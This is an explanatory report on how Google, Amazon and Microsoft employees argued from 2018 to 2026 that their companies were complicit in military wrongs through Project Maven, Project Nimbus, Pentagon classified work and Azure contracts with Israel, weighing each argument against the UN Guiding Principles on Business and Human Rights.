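# Tech workers' complicity arguments against military AI and cloud contracts, 2018 to 2026

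## What complicity means, and the 2018 Google letter against Project Maven

Since 2018, employees of Google, Amazon and Microsoft have campaigned against their employers' sales of artificial intelligence and cloud computing (storage, processing power and software rented over the internet) to armed forces. In the first large campaign, in 2018, Google staff objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and uses AI to analyse drone footage. From 2021, workers at Google and Amazon opposed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion for the two companies to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In 2024, a group of Microsoft employees called No Azure for Apartheid began campaigning against the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

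The workers' complicity argument has four steps: the customer does wrong, the company's product contributes to it, the company knows or should know this, and so the company must stop. An opponent can attack any step. The customer may be acting lawfully, or the product may be too ordinary to count as help. The supplier may be unable to see what its customer does with the servers it rents out. A supplier that does know may do more good by staying and pressing for change than by leaving. Some employees also apply the argument to themselves, because they wrote the code.

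A company is morally complicit when it deserves blame for helping with, or profiting from, someone else's wrong. Legal complicity is narrower because a prosecutor or claimant has to prove specific elements, such as those of aiding and abetting (legal responsibility for helping someone else commit a crime or other wrong). A company can therefore escape liability for conduct that many people would find shameful.

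Most of the vocabulary comes from two bodies of law. International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, chiefly the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols. Human rights law is the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect and protect the rights of people under their jurisdiction.

### Three ways a company can relate to a harm

Human rights treaties mainly bind states. The best-known standard for companies is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under these principles, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, as well as international humanitarian law in armed conflict. The principles are not binding and expressly create no new obligations in international law. They call for human rights due diligence, which is a company's continuing work to find,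 prevent and account for harm to people that is linked to its business.

How much a company should do about a harm depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or is only directly linked to it through a customer or supplier. This distinction applies, for example, when a cloud company sells services to a police force that unlawfully tracks journalists.

| Relation to the harm | In the cloud example | What the company should do |
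|---|---|---|
| Causing it | The company's own staff read the journalists' stored emails without lawful grounds | Stop, and help to repair the damage |
| Contributing to it | The company's engineers build a face-recognition tool for the force, knowing whom it wants to follow | Stop contributing, use leverage to reduce the harm that remains, and help to repair the damage |
| Direct link only | The force keeps its files on ordinary rented storage, and the company has no part in the tracking | Use leverage; if it has none and can gain none, consider ending the contract |

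Leverage here means the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever does the harm. A company considering leaving should also weigh the harm its departure might do.

The line between the second and third rows is blurry. John Ruggie, the UN special representative who drafted the principles, later described a continuum between contribution and direct linkage. He said a company's place on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it could or should have known, and what it did to reduce the damage. Disputes over military cloud contracts are often about which side of this line a company is on, because a company that is only linked to a harm may keep the customer while it tries to change the customer's conduct.

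The same UN commentary distinguishes between the non-legal and legal senses of complicity. In the non-legal sense, people may see a company as complicit because it appears to benefit from another party's abuse. In law, most countries prohibit complicity in a crime, and some can prosecute companies for it.

### What Google supplied to Project Maven

Bob Work, then US deputy defense secretary, started Maven in April 2017. Military drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch, and the programme's first job was to have software do some of the watching. Conger and Cameron, whose Gizmodo article *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* revealed Google's role, reported that the Pentagon wanted automatic detection of objects in as many as 38 categories. Maven also let the military track individuals as they came and went from different locations. Google signed its contract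 in September 2017, and by December Maven was reportedly in use against the Islamic State.

The Gizmodo report appeared on 6 March 2018, after word of the project spread on an internal Google mailing list. *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) reported Google's confirmation the same day.

Google and its critics described the product differently. A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The employees called the product a "customized AI surveillance engine". The academics who later supported them wrote that Google was providing engineering expertise as well as open-source code. A Defense Department spokesperson declined to clarify Google's role.

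The disagreement affects the second step of the complicity argument. Anyone can download TensorFlow, so if that was all the Pentagon got, Google's withdrawal would have changed little. Custom work by Google's engineers is much harder to replace and is closer to what the UN Guiding Principles call contribution. Google later described the contract as drone video and low-resolution object identification using AI, which sounds more like an application than a general toolkit.

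### The letter of April 2018

The employees addressed their letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. More than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed it by 4 April, when the New York Times published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full text, which is about 300 words long.

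The signatories opened by saying they believed Google "should not be in the business of war". They demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately, and that it draft, publicise and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". The second demand is much broader than the first, because it covers contractors as well as Google and has no exception for defensive systems or for wars that most people would think just.

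They described Maven as software that takes "wide area motion imagery" from US government drones, detects vehicles and other objects, tracks their movements and passes the results to the Defense Department. Such imagery can cover a whole town at once. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) quotes the department's own account, which mentions only full-motion video, the narrower view from an ordinary drone camera. The two accounts may refer to different stages of the programme, since the academics wrote that the Pentagon planned to extend Maven to town-wide cameras later.

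The letter states its central moral claim in one sentence: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." The signatories thereby rejected toolmakers' common defence that responsibility passes to the buyer along with the goods. They added that building technology to assist military surveillance, "and potentially lethal outcomes", was not acceptable.

Much of the rest of the letter concerns Google's interests. In every paragraph from the third onward, the signatories warned of damage to the company's brand, its ability to recruit, its reputation or the public's trust. They wrote that Google would join the ranks of Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics. They answered the point that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part by saying that Google's history, its motto "don't be evil" and its reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart. They also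 cited a line from Google's stated values, that every user is trusting the company. This appeal to trust does not depend on complicity, because a user in Karachi might stop trusting a company that works for the US military even if every American drone strike were lawful.

The letter cites no law of war or human rights standard, and the words "law", "rights" and "complicity" do not occur in it. The later campaigns do rely on such law. The signatories also did not name an unlawful strike, a victim or a country over which the drones flew. The letter therefore lacks most of the first step of a complicity argument, which is to identify the wrong. It identifies a product and Google's contribution, and it demands that Google stop, but the wrong is either war in general or something the reader has to supply.

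That gap helped the organisers, because people who disagreed about American drone policy could all sign a statement that Google should stay out of it. It also meant that no fact about Maven could settle the argument, since evidence that a particular strike broke the law would not show whether a search company belongs in the business of war.

### Google's defence, and the employees' reply

Google said publicly that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons".

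The signatories answered that these assurances ruled out only a narrow set of direct applications. The Pentagon was the customer, they argued, and its staff could easily use the software to fly drones or launch weapons once it was delivered. Their argument was about what might happen, and they offered no evidence that anyone had yet used Google's code in these ways.

Still, the reply is more convincing. Greene's assurances concerned what the software would do by itself, whereas the employees worried about what people would do with its output. An analyst can pass a flagged image of a truck to someone who orders a strike, even if the software doesn't fly the drone or launch the weapon. Conger and Cameron reported that Maven's chief, the Marine Corps colonel Drew Cukor, had told an industry conference in 2017 that cooperation between people and computers was crucial to helping weapon systems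 detect objects. In June, Greene (2018) conceded part of the point in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, acknowledging that the company "can not control all downstream uses of our technology".

### The researchers' letter

In May 2018 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that campaigns against autonomous weapons, brought legal argument into the dispute from outside the company with a letter supporting the employees. Its writers included Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and former Google employee Lilly Irani. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* records more than 90 academic signatories when the letter was released. ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* had 1,179 by 25 June, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

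The researchers supplied the first step that the employees had left out. They wrote that through Maven, Google "becomes implicated in the questionable practice of targeted killings". They singled out signature strikes, in which the attacker does not know who the target is but infers from a pattern of behaviour seen from the air that the person is probably a militant. They wrote that the legality of these operations had "come into question under international and U.S. law". On international law, they cited statements by two UN special rapporteurs, Ben Emmerson on counter-terrorism and Christof Heyns on extrajudicial executions. They also objected to counting all adult men in a strike area as militants.

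The researchers also worried that once commanders came to trust the software, they might reduce human review or drop it. The Pentagon already planned to install image analysis on drones, including armed ones. The researchers' other worry was that Google might combine what it knew about its users' daily lives with military surveillance data. So they asked for more than the employees did: an end to the contract, a promise to keep users' personal data out of military operations, and support for a ban on autonomous weapons.

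The letter only sketches a legal case. It said that the legality of the strikes was in question, which is weaker than saying that they were unlawful. It named no rule of international humanitarian law, although the obvious candidate is the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians. It gave no example of a signature strike that used Maven, and the initial trials it described involved video from a small surveillance drone. Even so, later campaigns would use recognisably the same form of argument, linking a specific practice to a body of law that may forbid it and a supplier whose product supports it.

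### National defence and precision

The Pentagon's supporters also had a serious case. At the same 2017 conference, Cukor argued that the United States was in an AI arms race, that no company could sell the government a finished system, and that the only way to build one was "with commercial partners alongside us". Greg Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had written that before Maven nobody in the department knew how to buy or field AI properly. Both remarks rest on the argument that a democracy is entitled to defend itself and needs good technology to do so. On this view, if the best engineers refuse to help, the country will still fight its wars but with worse tools.

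The employees did not really answer this. They never claimed that the United States should do without such software, only that Google should not build it, because of what made Google unusual. Asaro's *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped* makes the point more strongly and asks whether a global company with intimate access to billions of lives should "bolster one country's military dominance". That is a reason for a multinational with users everywhere not to work for any one country's military. It does not show that the work is wrong, and it would leave Raytheon free to do it. The tech workers behind a broader petition, aimed at IBM, Microsoft and Amazon as well as Google, could not avoid the question this way, because they held that tech companies in general should stay out of the business of war.

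The second objection is that image analysis software can make strikes more precise. Greene wrote of the Maven contract that "saving lives was the overarching intent", without specifying whose lives. The natural reading is that better image analysis protects soldiers and may also spare civilians. If the software picks out a bus, or a person walking into the frame, an analyst may be able to stop a strike that would otherwise go ahead. On this view, withdrawal also harms people, though nobody can identify them.

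Whether the objection works depends on why civilians die. If they die because they are misidentified, more accurate analysis helps, and an engineer who improves it may do more good than one who resigns. It helps much less if the problem is the rule for choosing targets, because tracking a man accurately does not make him a lawful target. ICRAC's signatories had anticipated the objection, writing that the problems "cannot be reduced to the accuracy of image analysis algorithms". Better analysis may also make strikes easier to order, so fewer errors per strike need not mean fewer deaths. Neither Greene nor the researchers offered figures on civilian casualties, so in 2018 both sides were arguing from what seemed plausible.

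### What the protest achieved

By 1 June more than 4,000 employees had signed and at least a dozen had resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, put the resignations at "dozens", but Gray's figure of "about a dozen", taken from Gizmodo's original report, is probably safer. People also left over Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and concerns about diversity, according to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*.

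On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that the 18-month contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". The employees had asked for immediate cancellation, but Greene wrote on 7 June that Google "honors its contracts", so the work could continue for another nine months. Her division was still pursuing JEDI, a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract.

Google's reported motives were practical. Greene told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android Authority (2018), which was relaying Gizmodo. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, reported that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. In neither account did Google accept that Maven was wrong. The employees seem to have won because of the harm they could do to Google, and most of their letter had also been about harm to the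 company.

Their second demand produced the AI Principles, which Google published on 7 June 2018. Along with seven general aims, the company listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- technologies that gather or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
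- technologies whose "purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, partly to "keep service members and civilians safe". This was well short of a promise never to build warfare technology.

The new rules might not have excluded Maven. The software's principal purpose was to label objects such as trucks in drone video, so the answer depends on whether that labeling "directly" facilitates injury. According to Google's own account of the contract, it did not. Kelleher complained that the company had not specified which weapons or norms it meant, at a time when the United States was rewriting many of those norms. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai also did not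 explain how anyone would hold Google to the principles.

The fourth exclusion brought international law into Google's own policy, although the employees had not asked for it. It tests the purpose of the technology, whereas the UN Guiding Principles require a company to look at the effects on people, including effects that come about through its customers. Rented storage has an innocent purpose whatever the customer keeps there, so a cloud service can satisfy Google's wording and still be directly linked to a serious abuse. Google also undertook to consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools, integrating them for a customer or developing custom solutions, which is close to asking where a supplier sits on Ruggie's continuum. Google removed the explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on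 military contracts*, a report on a new employee letter against Pentagon work.

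## Google and Amazon workers against Project Nimbus, from 2021

Project Nimbus supplies general computing to the whole Israeli government, whereas Maven was one tool for one department. Google and Amazon won the contract in spring 2021, and they rent out computing capacity from data centres they run in Israel. The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, which draws on internal Google documents, lists the services as processing power for applications and AI tools, software that detects objects in images and video, data storage and analysis, and videoconferencing.

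Google expected $1.26 billion from Project Nimbus customers between 2021 and 2028. Israel's Ministry of Defense would provide $525 million of this, or about 42 per cent, and the rest of the central government $208 million. The remainder would come from local governments and some health care providers. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) identifies two more customers that matter to the workers' case, the state-owned weapons manufacturer Israel Aerospace Industries and the Israel Land Authority, a state agency whose duties include distributing land in the occupied West Bank.

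### The anonymous letter of 12 October 2021

The workers who wrote to the Guardian that day called themselves "employees of conscience" and withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Common Dreams' *'A Huge Deal'*, which quotes the letter at length, reports nearly 100 signatories at Google and more than 300 at Amazon, far fewer than had signed against Maven. The workers called on both companies to reject Nimbus and cut ties with the Israeli military. Their letter uses legal terms and contains all four steps of the complicity argument.

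| Step | What the workers wrote | Where an opponent could press |
|---|---|---|
| The customer does wrong | Israel collects data on Palestinians unlawfully, builds "illegal settlements", and has carried out attacks that led to International Criminal Court investigations | An investigation is not a verdict |
| The product contributes | Nimbus "allows for further surveillance" and "facilitates expansion" of the settlements | The contract was about five months old, and the workers gave no example of its use |
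| The company knows or should know | The companies signed in the week that Israeli forces attacked Gaza, killing nearly 250 people | Knowing about a war is different from knowing what a customer does on a server |
| The company must stop | Both companies should pull out | Nimbus also serves civilian bodies with no part in the alleged wrongs |

Of the legal terms, "illegal settlements" is the best supported, because the International Court of Justice had advised in 2004 that the settlements breach international law, a view Israel rejects. "Unlawful data collection" is much weaker, because the workers did not say which law was broken. The reference to the International Criminal Court shows that prosecutors took the allegations seriously, but that court tries individuals, so even a conviction would not by itself make a cloud supplier complicit.

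Still, the workers' objections had changed considerably since the Maven letter. They now named a customer and its alleged violations, and they opposed infrastructure that a tax office could use as easily as an army, rather than a single weapons-related tool. Evidence could now support or weaken their case. For instance, if the Land Authority used Google's services to allocate settlement land, that would support their claim about settlements. They also asked their employers to stop working for "any and all militarized organizations", a broader demand that is close to the 2018 position and doesn't depend on proof about Israel.

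No Tech for Apartheid began the next day as a separate campaign by more than 40 outside organisations, including Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change, a Muslim-led American group. Their launch statement, Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers*, accuses Israel of apartheid, whereas the workers had written of "systematic discrimination". The organisers also differed in how much they claimed to know. Stefanie Fox of Jewish Voice for Peace made what was then the safer claim, that the Israeli military "can" use the services for surveillance. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future said, without offering evidence, that the companies' technology already "powers drones, surveillance, and sophisticated weaponry".

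Google workers used stronger language after the Gaza war began in October 2023. *Workers Call on Google Leadership to Drop Nimbus and Publicly Condemn Genocide* called Israel's conduct genocide. It accused Google of being "complicit in the mass surveillance" that enables the occupation, a narrower charge than the title suggests. It also mentioned a 2021 petition against Nimbus with more than 1,100 Google signatures, so the anonymous letter understates the opposition at the time.

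### What the Israeli military does with the services

Google says Nimbus is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". It also says the ministries using its commercial cloud agree to its terms of service and its acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may not do.

This describes what the contract is for but not what the customer may do. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli government overview under which the state "may make any use of any service included in the supplier's catalog". Israel's finance ministry also announced in 2021 that Nimbus would serve the "defense establishment".

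Google's statement may still be accurate in a narrow sense. According to its internal reports, the Ministry of Defense and the security agency Shin Bet would put unclassified work on Nimbus, and a second contract, code-named Natrolite, would cover classified work. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its involvement in Natrolite, and its statement about Nimbus does not cover any classified work elsewhere.

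Most of the public evidence about Google concerns what its tools can do. Training materials leaked in 2022 show that the company made its full set of cloud AI tools available to Nimbus customers, including the Ministry of Defense. The tools can detect faces, track objects and attempt to read people's emotions. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, writes that the ministry has used these tools to identify and surveil Palestinians, and links to a March 2024 New York Times report. But that report concerned a facial recognition programme in Gaza that used Google Photos, a consumer service, and does not show that the military used Nimbus to identify or surveil Palestinians.

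The evidence about Amazon is more specific. In November 2026 the Guardian reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. The department responsible, called Rolling Stone, wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image recognition service. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the military reportedly used Rekognition early in the war to identify Israeli hostages as well as suspected militants. Finding hostages is a legitimate aim, so the use of facial recognition in Gaza is not enough to determine whether the military did wrong.

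BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, summarising Haaretz, says it is uncertain whether the system ever became operational. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, adds that the documents do not establish that Rekognition determined any particular detention or arrest. The upload and its purpose are documented, but harm to particular people in the photographs is still an inference.

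Amazon's cloud division replied that it has no "visibility" into what customers run. This is a weak answer here because the military reportedly told Amazon what the photographs were for (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*), so Amazon could know about this use without seeing what the military ran.

A workers' group called Amazon Worker Intifada responded with a petition asking Amazon to end sales of facial recognition to Israel, investigate how customers use Rekognition, and protect staff who discuss the matter. By 20 November, 248 employees had signed, according to *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026). Ahmed Shahrour, an organiser whom Amazon had fired, pointed to the company's 2020 moratorium on police use of Rekognition in the United States. The moratorium helps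 the workers' case because Amazon had shown that it could withhold one product from a class of customers without closing their accounts.

How much the companies contribute to any wrong depends on the service. Under the UN Guiding Principles, if the Land Authority only keeps files on storage rented from Google, Google is directly linked to the agency's allocation of West Bank land but has probably not contributed to it, because the agency could keep the same files elsewhere. The workers therefore claim more than the public evidence shows when they use the word "facilitates". Amazon's Rekognition is closer to contribution, because the software would match the faces itself.

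Beyond renting out servers to Israel, Google also planned a "Classified Team" of its own Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the state that they could not share with the rest of the company. They would train with Israeli security agencies and take part in joint drills. Google staff wrote that the company handled sensitive information this way for no other country. These plans make the arrangement hard to describe as an off-the-shelf product, though they do not prove that Google helped with an abuse.

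### Google's own warnings

In early 2021, before the workers' letter, Google's lawyers, policy staff and consultants raised much the same objection as the company prepared its bid. They warned that its cloud could become linked to "the facilitation of human rights violations, including Israeli activity in the West Bank", and they also worried about Google's reputation.

Business for Social Responsibility, the human rights consultancy that Google hired, recommended keeping AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers. Google had done this in other countries, according to The New York Times, but not in Israel. The consultants also wanted Google to check how customers used the services and to write its AI Principles into the contract. The Israeli government did not add the principles.

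These warnings strengthen the third step of the complicity argument, since Google cannot easily say that nobody foresaw the risk. They do not show that Google knew of an actual abuse, because companies list possible harms before large deals and some of those harms never happen.

More damagingly for Google, its staff also foresaw how little the company would be able to monitor or control the government's use of the software. They expected "very limited visibility" into that use. They wrote that customers could use the services for any purpose that didn't violate the law applying to them, and that Nimbus would fall under exclusive Israeli jurisdiction. The contract could therefore allow a practice that Israeli law permits, even if an international court considered it unlawful.

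Reports differ on whether Google can suspend service. The New York Times found that Israel had accepted Google's right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy. But according to the government overview, only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply, and Israel's finance ministry told The Intercept that these are confidential. In 2021, a finance ministry lawyer said the tender requirements did not allow the companies to terminate service. Israel can extend the contract to a total of 23 years.

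Both accounts can be true if Google may suspend one user for a breach but may not leave the contract. Even so, the right to suspend users is probably of little use against human rights abuses. Google's staff thought Israel was unlikely to break the acceptable use policy because the government "should not be posting harmful content itself", which suggests they read the policy as a rule about content. They also wrote that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the government's favour. Google would also have to detect a breach before it could act on it.

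Israel had an understandable reason to want such terms. A government that moves its ministries and hospitals onto foreign companies' servers will not want to lose service because of a boycott or a revolt among those companies' employees. But by agreeing to the terms, the companies gave up much of the leverage that the UN Guiding Principles expect them to use. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that Google's acceptance that it could not screen "flies against the whole idea of due diligence". EFF (2024), the American digital rights group, asked Google what checks it had made before signing and after press reports of abuse. In 2025 the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, recommended voting against a shareholder proposal for an independent audit and said that existing oversight was enough.

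Leaked documents revealed another restriction in October 2025. If a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret, the companies must alert Israel with a coded signal that identifies the country. If they conclude they cannot send the signal, they must pay Israel 100,000 shekels, about $30,000, according to excerpts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Legal experts said the signal could break American secrecy rules. Neither company told the Guardian whether it had ever used the code.

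### The sit-ins and dismissals of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. National Review reports that No Tech for Apartheid organised the protest, that it lasted ten hours, and that police arrested at least nine people who refused to leave. Google fired at least 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week. No Tech for Apartheid put the total at about 50, a figure Google declined to confirm.

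Google said that the 28 employees it fired had disrupted work, according to Wiessner of Reuters. The employees filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces American labour law. AP's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint* describes the filing as an attempt to get their jobs back. They said, as quoted by Claims Journal, that Google had punished them for actual or "perceived participation" in a peaceful protest that was "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work".

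The last phrase matters because American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but protects them much less when they protest about foreign policy. So the workers had to present a dispute about Palestinians' rights as one about their own jobs. Their best argument is that they were objecting to what their employer might do with their labour.

No ruling on the complaint had been reported as of December 2026, though the board may have closed or settled it without publicity. In a related case, Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings* reports a board attorney's opinion, released in September 2026, that Microsoft's firing of two organisers was lawful because their protest was not clearly enough tied to their work. Experts told Law360 that workers fired over such protests face a difficult legal fight. The Google sit-ins concerned a Google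 contract, which may make the tie easier to show. In July 2026, Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* reported that part of a separate suit by a former employee could proceed.

### From the 2025 policy change to classified Pentagon work

Employees also tried to hold Google to its own principles. At a staff meeting in October 2024, someone asked Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, how the company ensured that Nimbus complied with those principles. Walker replied that everything on the public cloud was subject to Google's acceptable use policy and terms of service. In February 2025 Google removed the pledges against weapons and surveillance from the principles. The revised version still refers to human oversight, international law and human rights, so employees can still accuse Google of violating its principles, but they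 can no longer cite an explicit ban on building weapons.

In April 2026 more than 600 employees wrote to Google's chief executive asking the company to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They came from Google's cloud division and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, and included more than 18 senior staff. According to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026), they also wanted Google to disclose its existing Defense Department contracts and set up a permanent ethics board with employee members.

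The signatories feared lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and argued that on classified networks such uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". This changes the third step of the complicity argument, because they held that a company should not supply a customer whose conduct it cannot know about. The same reasoning would count against Nimbus, given what Google's staff had written about limited visibility.

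This standard is demanding because any military has to keep some operations secret, and the signatories would rule out all classified work, including defensive work. Senior defence officials held instead that the armed forces should be free to use commercial AI in any legal situation.

About a day after the letter became public, news came that Google had signed. Breese reports that the contract permits "any lawful government purpose", which covers planning missions and targeting weapons with Google's AI. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of BBC reporting, adds that the contract bars domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract addresses both harms the employees named, but someone has to decide what oversight is appropriate. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, said that Google seemed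 to have no power to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI. Google answered that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, under its acceptable use policy and AI Principles.

Refusing had also become riskier than in 2018. The Pentagon had cut ties with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, after it sought contractual bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 1 May the department named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's withdrawal would have limited the Pentagon less because seven other suppliers were available, and 600 signatures were a smaller threat than the Maven letter had been.

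Some opponents left Google. Collins (2026) reported in June, in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, that a Google director had resigned over the Pentagon contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts a failed attempt to stop the deal from inside. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October over the company's work with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori had worked on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids.

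Liguori did not help build the military products, so the usual argument for personal complicity, that an engineer wrote the code, does not apply. Liguori instead described the energy work as "building the nice face of the devil". On this view, an employee on a harmless project contributes by making the company look good. That contribution is much less direct than writing the code, and counting it as complicity could implicate almost any employee.

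Liguori spoke publicly despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. In early November 2026 a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce that clause against people who criticise Google after leaving.

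## Microsoft workers against Israeli military contracts, from 2024

Microsoft employees launched No Azure for Apartheid in May 2024, a month after the sit-ins at Google. Their petition, No Azure for Apartheid's *Microsoft: End Complicity in Apartheid and Genocide*, makes four demands of the company:

- end all Azure contracts and partnerships with the Israeli military and government;
- disclose all ties to the Israeli military, including weapons manufacturers, and carry out an independent audit of contracts, services and investments;
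- endorse an immediate and permanent ceasefire, as more than 1,000 employees had asked in an earlier petition;
- protect pro-Palestinian speech, actions and fundraising on internal company platforms.

The proposed audit is meant to ensure that nobody uses Microsoft's products to violate the UN Guiding Principles, the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols, or Microsoft's own Human Rights Statement. The Geneva Conventions help determine whether the customer is doing wrong, and the other two address what Microsoft should do about it. The Human Rights Statement is probably the most useful to employees, because Microsoft wrote it and cannot dismiss it as somebody else's rule. Microsoft also describes its human rights programme as aligned with the Guiding Principles, so Microsoft and the protesting workers mostly disagree about the facts and how the standards apply.

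The organisers' first demand is that Microsoft drop every Azure contract with the Israeli government, including any with civilian ministries, whatever the auditors might find. Julius Shan, an engineer whom Microsoft later fired, said there was no moral or legal way to do business with "an entity that is committing genocide". If that is right, how the customer uses a particular product hardly matters. The audit matters more to people who don't accept the charge of genocide but would object to a specific abuse.

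The petition also cites Microsoft's withdrawal from South Africa in April 1986, which the organisers say the company is proud of. This precedent makes it harder for Microsoft to argue that a software company should never judge a government. But it does not show that the two cases are alike, and whether Israel practises apartheid is part of the dispute.

### The workers' own complicity

The organisers give different reasons for saying that employees share in the wrong. Ibtihal Aboussad, who had worked on transcription software, wrote about this under the heading "We are Complicit" in an April 2025 email reproduced by The Daily Star. Aboussad wrote that nobody had disclosed that Microsoft would sell this work to the Israeli military, and that an engineer who knew it would help spy on Palestinians' phone calls would not have taken the job. This is the familiar argument that engineers are complicit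 in how the code they wrote is used. Its strength depends on which tools the military used on which calls, and the only AI service that Microsoft has publicly named in its sales to the ministry is language translation.

Shan worked on printing, so could not make that argument. In Alvarez's *Microsoft is an active partner in the genocide*, a podcast recorded at a protest, Shan says that this work "did not contribute directly" but that Israeli contracts help to pay every Microsoft salary, making the salaries "blood money". Like Liguori's reason for leaving DeepMind, Shan's argument applies to almost everyone at the company. It would also apply to shareholders and anyone whose pension fund holds the stock.

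A third organiser, Hossam Nasr, worked on Azure for three years and, by Nasr's account, did not know what the military did with it. Ignorance is a fair excuse for past work but not for continuing after finding out. This helps to explain why the campaign put so much effort into informing colleagues.

Other organisers argued from consent. A speaker at a protest in San Francisco in late 2025, quoted in Radio Free's *Microsoft Workers Refuse to Be Complicit in the Genocide* (2025), said workers "did not consent to have our labor be used" for war crimes. On this view, the company wrongs its employees by not telling them how their work is used. That is a better argument for disclosure, or for a right to refuse certain tasks, than for ending the contracts. More than 200 employees had by then pledged not to work on support requests from the Israeli military, which removes their own contribution but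 leaves the contract in place.

### From the petition to the encampment

Nasr told The New Arab in *Ex-Microsoft employees expose company's role in Gaza genocide* (2025) that the organisers had decided to pressure executives because appeals to their humanity had failed. Abdo Mohamed, another organiser, said the company took down internal links to the petition on the day of the launch.

On 24 October 2024 Nasr and Mohamed held a lunchtime vigil for Palestinians at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and the company dismissed both that evening. The organisers say the vigil followed the rules of Microsoft's employee giving campaign. Biesecker (2025) called the vigil unauthorised in *Microsoft hit with worker protest over its sale of AI*. Microsoft said only that it had acted under internal policy.

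The campaign gained better evidence in February 2025, when the Associated Press reported that an Israeli programme for selecting bombing targets had used AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI. Days later, five employees stood up at a staff meeting in T-shirts that together spelled "Does Our Code Kill Kids, Satya?", a question to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Biesecker also reports that some employees had spoken out in support of Israel and said that pro-Palestinian colleagues made them feel unsafe.

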